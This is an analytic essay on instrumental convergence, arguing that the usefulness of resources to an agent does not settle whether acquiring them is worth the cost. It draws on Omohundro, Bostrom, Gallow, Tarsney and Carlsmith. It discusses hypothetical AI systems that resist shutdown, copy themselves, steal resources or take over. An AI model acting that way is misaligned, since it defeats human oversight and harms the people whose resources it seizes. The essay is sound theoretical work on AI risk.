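# Gross and net usefulness of resources: when acquiring more is worth the cost

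## The claim that resources help with almost any goal, and the two claims inside it

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to want many of the same things. A hospice and a drug cartel, for example, can both use money. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed the idea mostly in writing about artificial intelligence, hoping to predict how a very capable machine would behave when nobody knows its goals. The reasoning also applies to people, companies and anything else that chooses actions to reach a goal.

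An agent's final goals are the things it values for their own sake. It values other things only instrumentally, as means to those goals. For example, someone who learns to drive in order to visit an aunt values the licence instrumentally and may value the aunt for her own sake. Resources are things an agent can use for many purposes, such as money, energy, matter and computing power. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to want the same means, and so are likely to pursue them. Resources are the standard example.

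### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argued in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, that having more of certain very basic resources helps with "almost all goals". These resources are space, time, matter and free energy (energy available to do work). His example was a chess-playing robot, which he argued would resist anyone who tried to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources. A robot that cares only about chess has no particular reason to avoid hurting others to get them. He defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system is built.

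Later versions spell out the steps. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observes that most goals take physical and computational resources, and that agents with more of them can usually bring about better outcomes. The chess robot runs its algorithms on computers, and with money it could buy chess books and hire tutors, so it will form the subgoals of getting computing power and money. Within a sentence, Omohundro moves from these subgoals to the robot breaking into computers and robbing banks. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gives the barest form of the argument, which is that anyone who wants to play good chess, and would play better with more resources, "should try to get more resources".

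That "should" comes from economics. A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable the agent finds it. An action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent, in the sense Omohundro borrows, behaves as if it were choosing the action with the highest expected utility. He defends this standard by arguing that agents who depart from it can lose resources and get nothing they value in return. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive around in circles, using up time and energy without ending up anywhere better.

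Suppose a chess robot's utility is the number of games it wins this year. It wins 100 games a year on its present computer and would win 160 a year on a better one. Trying to get the better computer takes three months, during which the robot plays no chess, and succeeds half the time. In the remaining nine months, the robot wins 120 games if the attempt succeeded and 75 if it failed. The expected utility of trying is therefore 97.5, compared with 100 for continuing to play on the present computer. More resources would help this robot win more games, as Omohundro supposes, but it still should not try to get them.

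### Bostrom's definition

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Omohundro's examples into a general thesis. He starts from the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals can be. A machine far more intelligent than any human might have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If that is right, we can't infer a machine's goals from its intelligence. But Bostrom suggests that we might still predict some of its intermediate aims, because so many different final goals would give it reason to adopt them.

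He calls instrumental values convergent when "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many situations and final goals, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued" by many intelligent agents. He discusses five: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources.

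Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He expects this way of predicting behaviour to work better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to recognise the reasons they have. That is true, but the same skill would also make them better at noticing when something useful is not worth acquiring.

People have based claims of very different strength on this definition. The weak thesis is that more resources would be useful for most final goals. The strong thesis is that most capable agents would pursue resources far enough to endanger others. The weak thesis could be true even if no agent ever tried to get more than it already had. Warnings about dangerous machines depend on a claim much closer to the strong thesis.

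### The inference in the middle

Bostrom's definition contains two claims, and the word "implying" signals that the second is inferred from the first. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates them in *Instrumental Divergence*, using the example of Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. The *convergent instrumental value thesis* is that having things such as power, technology and resources would probably help Sia get what she wants. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is that it will likely be "instrumentally rational for Sia to pursue" such things. Gallow finds the first thesis plausible for some of the items on Bostrom's list (for power, it is true by definition on some definitions of power) and spends the paper on the second.

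David Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction under other names. *Goal Realization* is the claim that several things would make an agent's final goal more likely to be achieved, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue several such things. Thorstad observes that the first claim is about what would serve individual goals, while the second is about what whole agents, who usually have several goals at once, will do. Goal Pursuit doesn't specify how far agents would go, so Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe requires an even stronger claim, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*.

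It is easy to move from one claim to the other without noticing. "More computing power would help" compares the robot with the extra computer to the same robot without it. Expected utility, however, ranks *actions*, such as trying to get the computer or playing chess. Only the first of these can lead to having the computer, and the attempt uses up resources and may fail. The value of having the computer is therefore one part of the calculation and cannot settle the ranking alone.

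Bostrom can be read more charitably in two ways. He often writes of instrumental *reasons*, and one reason can outweigh another. On that reading, the step from "this would help" to "the agent has some reason to get it" is fairly safe, but an agent can have some reason to do a thing and almost never do it. "Implying" can also be read loosely, as a remark about evidence, meaning that an observer who learns that something is useful for many goals should raise their estimate of how many agents pursue it. That seems right too, but how far to raise the estimate depends on what the thing costs and what else the agents could be doing, and the definition includes neither.

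Ordinary talk about incentives hides the gap between the two claims. Gallow reports that people in informal discussions often argue that Sia "will be incentivised" to achieve something and immediately conclude that she will probably pursue it. The phrase can mean that she would be better off if she succeeded, or that it is rational for her to try. Gallow calls the slide between these meanings a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged but goes on using an ambitious one. In the modest sense, nearly everybody has an incentive to win the lottery because they could use the money, yet plenty of people sensibly never buy a ticket. Forecasting what an agent will do requires establishing the ambitious claim, that trying is rational for that agent.

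Some recent writers define the thesis so that it covers only the modest claim. Thorstad collects three such statements, from Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Bales, all of whom say roughly that certain subgoals are useful for a wide variety of final goals. This definition is reasonable and makes the thesis easier to believe, but anyone who adopts it and wants to predict behaviour must argue for the other claim separately.

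### The would-be billionaire and the bank robbery

Gallow offers himself as a counterexample. A billion dollars might well help him pursue his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become a billionaire, because he does not value the wealth more than the time it would take to secure it, and he might well fail. He concludes that to know whether an agent will pursue something, we have to consider what the agent would gain and give up by pursuing it, the chances of success and failure, and how bad failure would be, and then do the same for the alternatives.

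One philosopher's career choice proves little by itself, since Bostrom's claim is about many agents, but the case is typical. Nearly everyone would find a billion dollars useful, for goals that have little in common, yet very few people organise their lives around getting it. Most people do pursue *some* money, but this doesn't support the inference from usefulness to pursuit, because the money they pursue differs from the money they don't mainly in how much they would have to give up to get it.

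The example does not depend on Gallow having other things to do with his life. He also considers a Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She could first enhance her own intelligence, develop advanced technology, or hoard resources, but each would delay the milk and so be irrational given her goal. This case is designed to make the point, since the errand is small and speed is part of the goal. A machine whose goal was to compute as many digits of pi as possible by the end of time could spend a long time on such preparations. The milk case shows that some useful things are not worth pursuing even for an agent with a single goal, but it is not evidence of how common goals like this one are.

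Some people have replied to Gallow in conversation that a superintelligence could get all these things at much lower cost than humans can, and so would be more willing to accept the costs. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent does not want, so assuming that Sia's costs are low means assuming something about her desires, which were supposed to be unknown.

Gallow's answer is only partly convincing. A more capable agent will presumably use fewer hours and joules on a plan, and fail less often, whatever it wants. The answer does block the inference from "few hours" to "low cost", since an hour can matter a lot to an agent in a hurry. Greater ability also improves the alternatives to acquiring resources, and whether acquiring them is worthwhile depends on how it compares with those alternatives. An agent that could make a fortune in a week could also do a great deal for its final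 goal by spending that week on it directly.

Thorstad's counterexample involves a different kind of obstacle, a conflict with his other values. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, because he also values the welfare of others, fairness and the rule of law. He might bend these scruples from time to time, but he would not abandon them even for a great deal of money. He still very much hopes that his employer will keep paying him every month. He seeks money through his salary but not through robbery, even though stolen money would be just as useful to him.

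Years of work and a good chance of failure keep Gallow from acquiring his billion. Thorstad removes that obstacle from his bank robbery example by stipulating that the robbery takes an afternoon and that he gets away with it. He still has a competing goal, his concern for the bank's customers, which counts against this particular means and stops him from using it. An economist might say that the difference is only bookkeeping, because a complete utility function for Thorstad would already include that concern and give the robbery a low expected utility, like any other bad plan. That is correct for calculating what he will do.

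The difference matters a good deal for predicting what *other* agents will do. An agent with exactly one goal has no competing goals, so nothing like Thorstad's scruple can restrain it. Omohundro deliberately made his chess robot this kind of agent, and he points out that nothing in its simple utility function gives a negative weight to murder. Gallow's objection still applies to the robot, because robbing banks takes time away from chess and could get the robot destroyed. The obstacles also respond differently to ability. As an agent grows more skilful, the time and risk involved in a robbery may shrink towards nothing, but a person who became a flawless bank robber would still have whatever scruples they had before. So a sceptic who appeals to time and risk has to say how large they remain for very capable agents. A sceptic who appeals to competing goals has to say why the agents would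 have such goals, which is a question about how people build and train them.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom said about costs

Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom held that agents simply take whatever is useful. Omohundro uses the word "drives" for tendencies that agents act on unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests an inner urge. He remarks that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, though doing so is instrumentally useful to people with all sorts of goals. Omohundro also recognizes goals to which the drives do not apply, such as a system's goal of turning itself off. He calls these goals "perverse" and thinks them irrelevant to most real systems. The abstract of the original paper, on Omohundro's page *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), already mentions exceptional systems that will want to modify their own utility functions.

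Omohundro also discusses trade-offs. He suggests that a system that has become very poor might accept payment for changing its goals to promote a marketer's products, giving up one drive to satisfy another. He explicitly treats efficiency as an investment, in which the system spends resources once to discover and install an improvement and then benefits for the rest of its life. In the 2008 talk, he says that a self-improving system will want to remove all its irrationalities "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The passages on acquiring resources contain no such condition. He lists trade among the ways to get resources, alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder, without asking which of them would be worth the resources they take.

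Omohundro comes closer to considering whether acquiring resources is worth the cost when he proposes remedies. He notes that human societies have laws and enforcement that usually keep sociopaths from doing harm, and he proposes both building autonomous systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with a similar legal and enforcement structure. Enforcement raises the cost of acquiring resources by theft, while cooperative goals supply the scruple that Thorstad has and the chess robot lacks. Omohundro evidently thought that either could change what an agent does, even if the resources remained just as useful.

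Bostrom is more explicit and qualifies the claim throughout his discussion. Knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire and then need storage and processing, so an agent might prefer less of both. His example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. An agent must weigh the benefits of better technology against the resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it in with the technology it already has. Even an agent with no rivals might leave a capability undeveloped because the benefits wouldn't justify the resources needed to develop it.

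Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion about resources, unlimited acquisition, applies only to a superintelligent "singleton", an agent that faces no significant rivals or opposition. With mature technology, he argues, such an agent could settle a large part of the universe for the one-off cost of building and launching a single self-reproducing probe, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources added little. The argument rightly includes an estimate of the cost. However, he concludes that agents without such a low-cost way to expand "may often find it not cost-effective" to invest anything in getting more. The same may hold for agents with competitors of similar power, and a latecomer may find that others have already taken everything within reach.

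Bostrom writes in a footnote that even an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". After making the paperclips, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there were 32 and that all of them met the specifications. Each check is worth less than the one before, and the agent continues only as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. If it has anything else worth doing, it may stop checking quite soon.

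A reader who knows only the famous definition will miss all this, and the fault is partly Bostrom's. His abstract is as bold as the definition. In it he writes that agents whose final goals differ widely "will pursue similar intermediary goals", since all of them have instrumental reasons for it. He brings in the costs later, case by case, but they should be part of the inference itself.

Carl Shulman's early reply to Omohundro, *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010), considered AI systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity. Shulman argued that for such systems, a lower chance of winning also means a weaker motive to fight, and that the key factor is how much a system expects to gain from cooperation compared with aggression. A system could therefore find humanity's resources very useful and still do better by cooperating than by trying to seize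 them.

### Gross and net usefulness

The *gross usefulness* of some resources is how much better an agent could achieve its goal if it had them without giving anything up to get them. Their *net usefulness* is how much better the agent expects to do by trying to acquire them than by taking its best alternative. For the chess robot considering a better computer, gross usefulness is 60 extra wins a year. When the chance of success is one half, net usefulness is a loss of two and a half wins. If the chance rises to four in five, the robot can expect 111 wins from trying, and net usefulness becomes a gain of 11. Gross usefulness stays at 60 wins because the computer itself hasn't changed.

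To estimate the gross usefulness of resources, we need to know the goal, what the agent already has and what the resources can do. Net usefulness also depends on how the agent would get them, since buying, borrowing and stealing a computer carry different costs and risks, and on what the agent would otherwise be doing. If someone offers the robot a year of easy opponents, the better computer becomes less worth pursuing, even though the computer is the same and just as hard to get. The weak thesis is a claim about gross usefulness, while the prediction that a rational agent will set out to get more resources is a claim about net usefulness.

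## When having more can never hurt, and when it can

It seems almost obvious that resources have gross usefulness, since an agent with more resources can leave the surplus unused, so the best result it can get is at least as good as before. The modest definitions that Thorstad collects rely only on the claim of gross usefulness.

Suppose someone gives the chess robot a second computer. The robot can leave it switched off and still do everything it could do with one, so it can win at least as many games as before. More generally, let *S* be the set of results an agent can achieve without an extra resource, and *T* the set it can achieve with it. If *T* contains everything in *S*, then the best member of *T* is at least as good as the best member of *S*, by whatever standard the agent uses. The main assumption here is what economists call *free disposal*, which means that anyone can discard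 unwanted goods at no cost.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent's goal, so it appeals to people who want to make a claim about nearly all goals. But it requires three conditions. The agent must be able to ignore or discard the surplus without effort or loss. Choosing must take no time or effort, so that a longer list of options is no harder to use than a short one. And other agents must not react to the surplus, since their reactions could change the results of the old options. Even when all three conditions hold, it follows only that the agent is no worse off.

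### Cost-free birthday candles

Gallow thinks that claims of this kind are uninteresting because they are so easy to establish. If we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, then more power is useful to every agent, because it helps the agent pursue its ends and an ability that costs nothing can do no harm. But Gallow writes that cost-free birthday candles and a cost-free ability to dance the Macarena are useful in the same sense. Nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent machine will probably have the candles or do the dance.

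The joke is fair, because an argument that works equally well for power and for candles gives us no reason to expect agents to seek power in particular. Gallow adds that power in this sense is relative to an agent's ends. If we don't know what an agent wants, we don't know what would count as power for it, and we have no reason to think that humanity would have less if the agent gained it.

### Tarsney's two results

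Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replies with a definition of power that doesn't mention the agent's ends. A *lottery*, in his terms, is a list of possible final outcomes with a probability for each. An agent in a given position can choose among many plans, including some that involve tossing coins, and each plan produces a lottery. Roughly, one position gives more power than another if it makes a wider range of lotteries available.

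Tarsney then asks which position an agent with a randomly drawn goal would choose. Three conditions on the draw are meant to capture complete ignorance about the goal. The draw must not favour any outcome over another, and it must not rule out any range of goals. It must also have no chance of producing an agent that values all outcomes equally, since such an agent would in effect have no goal. The agent maximises expected utility and chooses at random when two options tie.

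An agent at a vending machine chooses between two positions. In the poorer position it can get only tea. In the richer position it also has a coffee voucher, so it can get either tea or coffee. Ignoring agents that like both drinks equally, half of all random agents prefer coffee and choose the richer position. The other half prefer tea, which they can get in either position, so they pick one of the two positions with equal probability. A random agent therefore chooses the richer position three times out of four.

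Tarsney's first result generalises this example. If one position offers all the lotteries available in another, plus others, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first position. To prove this, Tarsney takes one of the extra lotteries and uses a standard theorem of geometry to show that some goal ranks it above everything in the smaller set. Goals that differ only slightly from that one also rank it above everything in the smaller set, so there is a positive chance of drawing an agent that strictly prefers the larger set. No agent strictly prefers the smaller set, because the larger one contains everything in it.

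The second result needs a different machine, which is broken and dispenses tea, coffee or water with probability one third each. A token lets its holder pick any drink and raise its probability to one half, leaving one quarter for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1 for tea, 0.5 for coffee and 0 for water has an expected utility of 0.5 without the token and 0.625 with it. An agent with different tastes would also gain by picking its favorite drink, unless it valued all three equally.

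We can draw the possible lotteries as points in a triangle with one drink at each corner. Without the token, the agent can only have the lottery at the centre. With it, the agent can reach any point in a smaller triangle around the centre, so it can move away from the centre in every direction. In Tarsney's terms, the poorer set lies in the *interior* of the richer one. A random agent is then almost certain to choose the richer position, because it can improve on whatever lottery it would have picked in the poorer position by shifting a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

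Tarsney admits that both results are "formally fairly elementary" but denies that they are tautologies, except perhaps in the sense that all mathematical truths are. Gallow's definition of power refers to the agent's own ends, and so guarantees that power will be useful. Tarsney's refers only to a range of lotteries, so he has to prove that random agents tend to prefer a wider range. He also thinks the results matter in practice, because an agent that strictly prefers a position will accept at least some small sacrifice or risk to reach it. The results also cover survival, because a dead agent has only one lottery left, which a living agent could more or less match by doing nothing.

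The reply only partly succeeds. The first result applies to candles as well as to power, since a free box of candles, like the coffee voucher, adds options and removes none. The second result is more promising because a candle widens an agent's range in only a few directions, while money or energy might widen it in all of them. If Tarsney's results separate resources from birthday candles, it is because only resources meet the stricter condition.

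Tarsney is cautious about whether generic resources meet this condition, and writes that assuming they help with *any* end "involves quite a bit of idealization". For example, an agent whose only wish is for a distant star to explode gains nothing from a larger bank account. The condition also fails whenever the poorer agent can already guarantee some outcome or rule one out. An agent that wants tea and is certain to get it has no use for a token. Guaranteed tea is a corner of the triangle, and no set of lotteries can surround a corner. Tarsney adds that most real choices involve trade-offs, so an agent will rarely if ever have an option that gives it everything another option does and more.

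Both the free-disposal argument and Tarsney's results also assume that owning something and ignoring it is the same outcome as never having owned it. Gallow distinguishes "small world" decisions, in which different choices can lead to the same outcome, from "grand world" decisions, in which outcomes are described in enough detail to show which choice led to them. He thinks we should use the grand-world description when predicting what real agents will do. On that description, a monk with a spare robe at the back of a cupboard is in a different outcome from a monk who never had one, and he may care about the difference. Neither monk then has access to all the lotteries available to the other, so Tarsney's two results do not apply.

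Tarsney discusses a similar case, an agent that dislikes seeking power in itself. He accepts that if such agents are possible, we can't be almost certain what a random agent will choose. But he argues that if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it, so random agents might still lean towards power. His argument is a reasonable defence of the first result, but his concession largely undermines the second.

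### Free information and its price

Tarsney compares his results to the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes several forerunners of the theorem, including an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson.

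The theorem closely resembles the free-disposal argument. An agent that is about to learn something can plan to ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. It can also plan to act differently depending on what it learns, so it has all its old plans and some new ones. The key step in the proof Torsell sets out is that choosing the best act separately for each possible observation gives an expected utility at least as high as choosing one act for all of them. The gain is zero only if the same act is best whatever the agent observes. Good wrote that his result justifies making an observation "provided that the cost is negligible".

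Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* uses a horse race to show what happens when the cost is not negligible. Two horses, A and B, are equally likely to win. A bet on either pays $1 if the horse wins and loses $2 if it doesn't. Without more information, each bet has an expected value of minus 50 cents, so the best choice is not to bet. Rain and sunshine are equally likely. Horse A has a three-quarters chance of winning in the rain, and horse B has the same chance in the sun. After hearing an accurate forecast, the bettor can back the likelier winner and expect to gain 25 cents (three quarters of $1, minus one quarter of $2).

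The forecast is therefore worth 25 cents. If it costs 10 cents, the bettor should buy it, for an expected gain of 15 cents. If it costs 40 cents, the bettor should not buy it, because doing so leads to an expected loss of 15 cents. The forecast is equally informative at both prices. Now suppose that a losing bet costs $4 instead of $2. Even a bet on the right horse then has an expected value of minus 25 cents, so the bettor will not bet whatever the forecast is. The forecast is still accurate and harmless, but it is now worth nothing to the bettor.

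Neth's main objection to Good's theorem applies even when the information is free. The proof assumes that agents are certain they will revise their beliefs correctly when they learn something, but Neth argues that a rational agent need not be certain of this. In the earlier example with the $2 loss, the bettor might think there is a one-in-five chance of getting muddled and backing the wrong horse for the weather. Backing the wrong horse has an expected value of minus $1.25. Listening to the forecast would then be worth minus 5 cents on average, so a bettor who maximises expected utility should refuse to hear it.

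The same doubt can arise about resources. Tarsney assumes that his agents are certain they will keep the same goals and go on maximising expected utility. A gambler who asks his sister to look after his wages lacks that certainty. He could keep the money and not bet it, but he does not expect to, so he is better off without it.

### Surpluses that are costly to keep

Holding costs are what an agent spends to keep, guard or manage resources it already has. A house needs repairs, and a gold bar needs a safe. These costs are separate from the cost of acquiring the resources and can arise even when the resources were a gift, so they count against gross usefulness.

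Holding costs alone do not refute the free-disposal argument, because an agent can throw away something that isn't worth keeping. The argument fails when the agent also loses something by throwing it away. If the agent gains *v* by using the surplus, loses *h* by keeping it and loses *d* by discarding it, its best outcome is the larger of *v* − *h* and −*d*. Suppose the chess robot's second computer would add five wins a year, but looking after it takes time in which the robot would have won eight games. Keeping it for the year means a net loss of three wins. If disposing of the computer takes time in which the robot would have won two games, the robot should dispose of it, but it would have been better off never receiving it.

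Electricity is a real example of a resource that people can have too much of. Energy is useful for almost any goal, but large power plants are expensive to stop and restart, so when local demand falls, their operators sometimes pay customers to take the surplus.

Extra money is rarely a burden, because a bank will store it for little or nothing and almost anyone will take it. Other goods are also safer to own when there is a market for them, since the owner can sell what it doesn't want. The assumption that an owner can get rid of unwanted resources at no cost, called free disposal, is therefore approximately true for money but not for a derelict building.

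### Longer menus

Some writers define power as having more options. Gallow replies that more options are not always useful, because choosing from a longer menu takes more deliberation, and that preferring a curated list is not irrational. Neth makes a similar point about information. Nobody thinks you must read every review before buying a vacuum cleaner, or think for a long time before braking at a red light.

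An agent can ignore new options and choose from the old list if it can tell which options are new without going through them all. AI agents built on language models often can't do this. They choose among software tools, such as a calculator or a calendar, by reading descriptions that a developer has put in the prompt. The model has to process all the descriptions, including those of tools it will never use. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that showing an agent every tool is "a neutral baseline". The full menu is certain to contain the right tool, but it is also more ambiguous, costs more to process and exposes the agent to more risky tools.

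Several experiments have found that extra tools can hurt performance. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of tools for scientific problems from 100 to 500 did not reliably improve performance, and in some configurations made answers less accurate. The suggested cause is that near-duplicates, such as two thermodynamic calculators with slightly different assumptions, crowd out the right tool. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), the success rates of several models fell as researchers added irrelevant tools.

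The more recent *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) found a milder effect. On one set of tasks, the researchers gave agents either ten extra tools or every tool available. The larger menus clearly increased the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) but had a less clear effect on success. The loss of accuracy may therefore be avoidable, at least on some tasks. The model must still process the extra descriptions unless someone shortens the menu first, which also takes work. These burdens are small compared with what a really useful tool can add, but they show that ignoring extra options can take resources.

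### When others react to what an agent has

Gallow also mentions that having a larger menu than other people may cause resentment and competition that damage your relationships. Leaving the surplus unused may not help, because people can react to what you have as well as to what you do with it. A villager who digs up a chest of gold and never spends any may still lose friends over it. In that case, the villager still has all the old options, but they no longer lead to the same results.

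The economist Thomas Schelling studied more calculated reactions. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that being more intelligent, richer or stronger can be a handicap in bargaining. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if they pay more than $16,000. At any higher price, the buyer would now do better to walk away. If the seller knows about the bet and would rather sell for $16,000 than not at all, the buyer gets the house for that price, and so gains by giving up freedom of choice.

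The tactic is risky. The seller may already have made a similar commitment not to accept less than $19,000, in which case there is no sale. The seller might also pay the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. And the commitment works only if the seller can see it.

The house example shows that having fewer options can help, but it doesn't show that having less money can. Suppose one buyer visibly has only $16,000, and another has $20,000 and pays $18,000. The poorer buyer gets a better price but ends up with only the house, while the richer buyer has the house and $2,000. Schelling's remark about weak governments comes closer to a counterexample to the gross claim. A government that can't collect taxes or control its balance of payments may receive help that others would refuse to give if it could manage its own resources. If the help is worth more than the resources the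 government lacks, it is better off without them.

Aumann and Peleg's *A note on Gale's example* (1974) gives an exact case in which a trader ends up with more of every good by starting with less. Alice has 20 units of one good, Bob has 10 units of another, and they have the same tastes. When they trade at market prices, Alice ends up with 4 units of her own good and 2 of Bob's. If she destroys half of her stock before the market opens, she ends up with 5 of each, because her good is now scarce enough to trade one for one with Bob's, whereas before it took 8 units to buy one of his. Any agent that wants more of both goods would therefore rather bring 10 units to market than 20.

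*Manipulation of market equilibrium via endowments* (Lahiri, 2008) describes a simpler market with money, in which the owner can also hide part of the stock. Suppose the owner has six units of a good and a single buyer has none, and each values the first two units at $10 each and any further units at $1 each. There is plenty for both, so the price is $1. The owner keeps two units, worth $20 to them, and sells four for $4, for a total of $24. If the owner destroys three units, the remaining three are scarce and the price rises to $10. The owner can then keep one and sell two, for a total of $30. If the owner hides three units instead, the price is still $10 and the owner also has the hidden units, for a total of at least $33.

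These cases depend on one trader having enough of the good to move the price. Lahiri notes that everyone in a finite economy has a little of this monopoly power, but that its effect is very small in a competitive economy. A farmer in a competitive economy who burned half their harvest would have half as much to sell at about the same price.

These cases do not refute every form of the free-disposal argument. If Alice starts with 20 units and can destroy 10 before trading begins, she can get everything she would have got by starting with 10. The owner in Lahiri's example does best by having six units and revealing only three. In both markets, the extra stock hurts only an owner who can neither hide it nor get rid of it in time.

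The nearly trivial version of the gross claim is therefore conditional. Having more cannot make an agent worse off if the agent will keep its goals and judgement, doesn't mind owning things, and can ignore or shed the surplus at no cost before anyone reacts to it. This holds for any resource, but it leaves open whether the agent gains anything. The bolder version is that, in the world as it is, having more resources would help most agents with most goals. Even a gift that costs nothing to acquire can be a counterexample. The bolder version is probably still true of money in ordinary amounts, which is cheap to store and easy to give away. It is much less certain for resources that are expensive to shut down, or for a fortune large enough to move prices or alarm other people.

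## Adding up what it costs to get resources

An agent usually has to work, wait or take a risk to get resources, and it could have spent the same time on its goal. To compare what the agent gains with what it gives up, let *U*(*x*) be the best result it can expect from position *x*, measured by its own goal. A position includes everything that affects what the agent can do from then on, such as its equipment, its remaining time and whether anyone has become suspicious of it.

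Gross usefulness compares two positions that differ only in the resources:

gross usefulness = *U*(with the extra resources) − *U*(without them)

Decision theorists measure the value of information in the same way, as Bostrom explains in a note.

Net usefulness compares actions. If an attempt to get the resources succeeds with probability *p*, then

net usefulness = *p* × *U*(after success) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(after failure) − *U*(best alternative)

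### A second server

Suppose an agent's goal is to check as many insurance cases as possible in 100 days. It checks 10 a day, and a second server would double that rate. It would check 2,000 cases if it had the second server from the start and 1,000 without it, so the server's gross usefulness is 1,000 cases.

To get the server, the agent must spend 20 days on applications and meetings, during which it checks nothing. If it succeeds, it checks 20 cases a day for the remaining 80 days, or 1,600 in total. If it fails, it checks 10 a day, or 800 in total. If it never tries, it checks 10 a day for all 100 days, or 1,000 in total. With an even chance of success, trying gives 1,200 cases on average, so its net usefulness is 200 cases. With a one-in-ten chance, trying gives 880 on average, so its net usefulness is -120 cases.

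Somewhere between those two probabilities, trying and not trying are equally good. To find the point, set net usefulness to zero and solve for *p*:

break-even probability = [*U*(best alternative) − *U*(after failure)] / [*U*(after success) − *U*(after failure)]

The numerator is what the agent loses by trying and failing, which is 200 cases. The denominator is the difference that success makes once the agent has tried, which is 800 cases. The break-even probability is therefore 25%. If the numerator is larger than the denominator, no chance of success is high enough to make trying worthwhile. The calculation uses 800 cases rather than the server's gross usefulness of 1,000 because a fifth of the days for using the server have passed by the time the agent gets it.

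The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes much the same comparison in words, in the second essay of a 2025 series on how to solve the alignment problem. His example is an employee considering hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, after which she would have to move abroad and live under another name. Her best alternative is to keep doing her job. *U*(after success) is how much she would value $10 million as a fugitive, which may be far less than she would value it in her present life. Carlsmith also separates the "pay-out" from the "path", meaning what she has to do to get it, because she may dislike lying and stealing even if both go well.

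If success is practically certain, the term for failure drops out, and success only has to be better than the best alternative. Carlsmith thinks that classic arguments about superintelligent machines mostly rely on this special case, in which a machine could take over the world easily and in many ways. An earlier version, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observes that the argument becomes much more complicated when the chance of success is well below 100%. We then need to know how bad failure would be for the machine, and exactly how much better success would be than its best harmless option.

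### The best alternative

So far the agent's only alternative has been to carry on as before. Suppose it could instead spend 10 days improving its code and then check 15 cases a day on its present server, for a total of 1,350 cases. If it can either do this or try to get the new server, but not both, the break-even probability for the new server rises from 25% to about 69% (550 divided by 800). An attempt with an even chance of success would still yield 200 more cases on average than carrying on as before, but 150 fewer than improving the code.

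Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that an agent gives up. Here it is 1,350 cases, partly because the agent has to choose between the two options. Suppose instead that it can both improve the code and go after the server, and that the two improvements multiply to give 30 cases a day. After 30 days of preparation, it would check 2,100 cases if it got the server and 1,050 if it didn't. Doing both would then break even with improving the code alone if the chance of getting the server were about 29%. A good alternative is a strong reason against acquiring resources only when the agent can't do both.

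By the same reasoning, effort and delay count against acquiring a resource only to the extent that they displace something of value. If no cases arrive until day 21, the agent can spend the first 20 days trying to get the server and still check 800 cases if it fails, the same number as if it had never tried. The break-even probability is then zero, so any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile. A person who hates paperwork might still decline, because the paperwork would displace three weeks they would otherwise enjoy.

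Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, a wiki article defending the thesis, warns against comparing a strategy only with doing nothing. If you badly needed to get to San Francisco, buying a plane ticket from the article's author for $20,000 would be better than staying at home, but worse than buying one from someone else for $400. To conclude that most goals favour a strategy, we have to believe that no alternative would serve most of them better.

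Arbital applies this rule to peaceful strategies too. A machine that wanted only paperclips might make more of them by trading with humans than by doing nothing, but it would trade only if no other option yielded more. The article supposes that, if nobody opposed it, the machine could make 10^55 paperclips by spreading as far as possible and absorbing all the matter it could reach. Trade would then have to yield more than that. The absence of opposition is a large assumption, but the logic is sound. A high return from acquisition makes it harder for any alternative to be the best option, just as the improved code made it harder for the server.

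The article also suggests that the warning matters less for a strategy as general as "acquire resources", because the best plan is unlikely to involve no acquisition. In its example, a very capable player must choose, at the start of a complicated game, between gathering more resources later and never gathering any more. Most players would presumably choose the first, but that option covers every method of acquisition at every future date and commits the player to none of them. Similarly, the agent with the insurance cases would rather keep the possibility of getting a second server, but it might still be right to turn down every server it could ever apply for.

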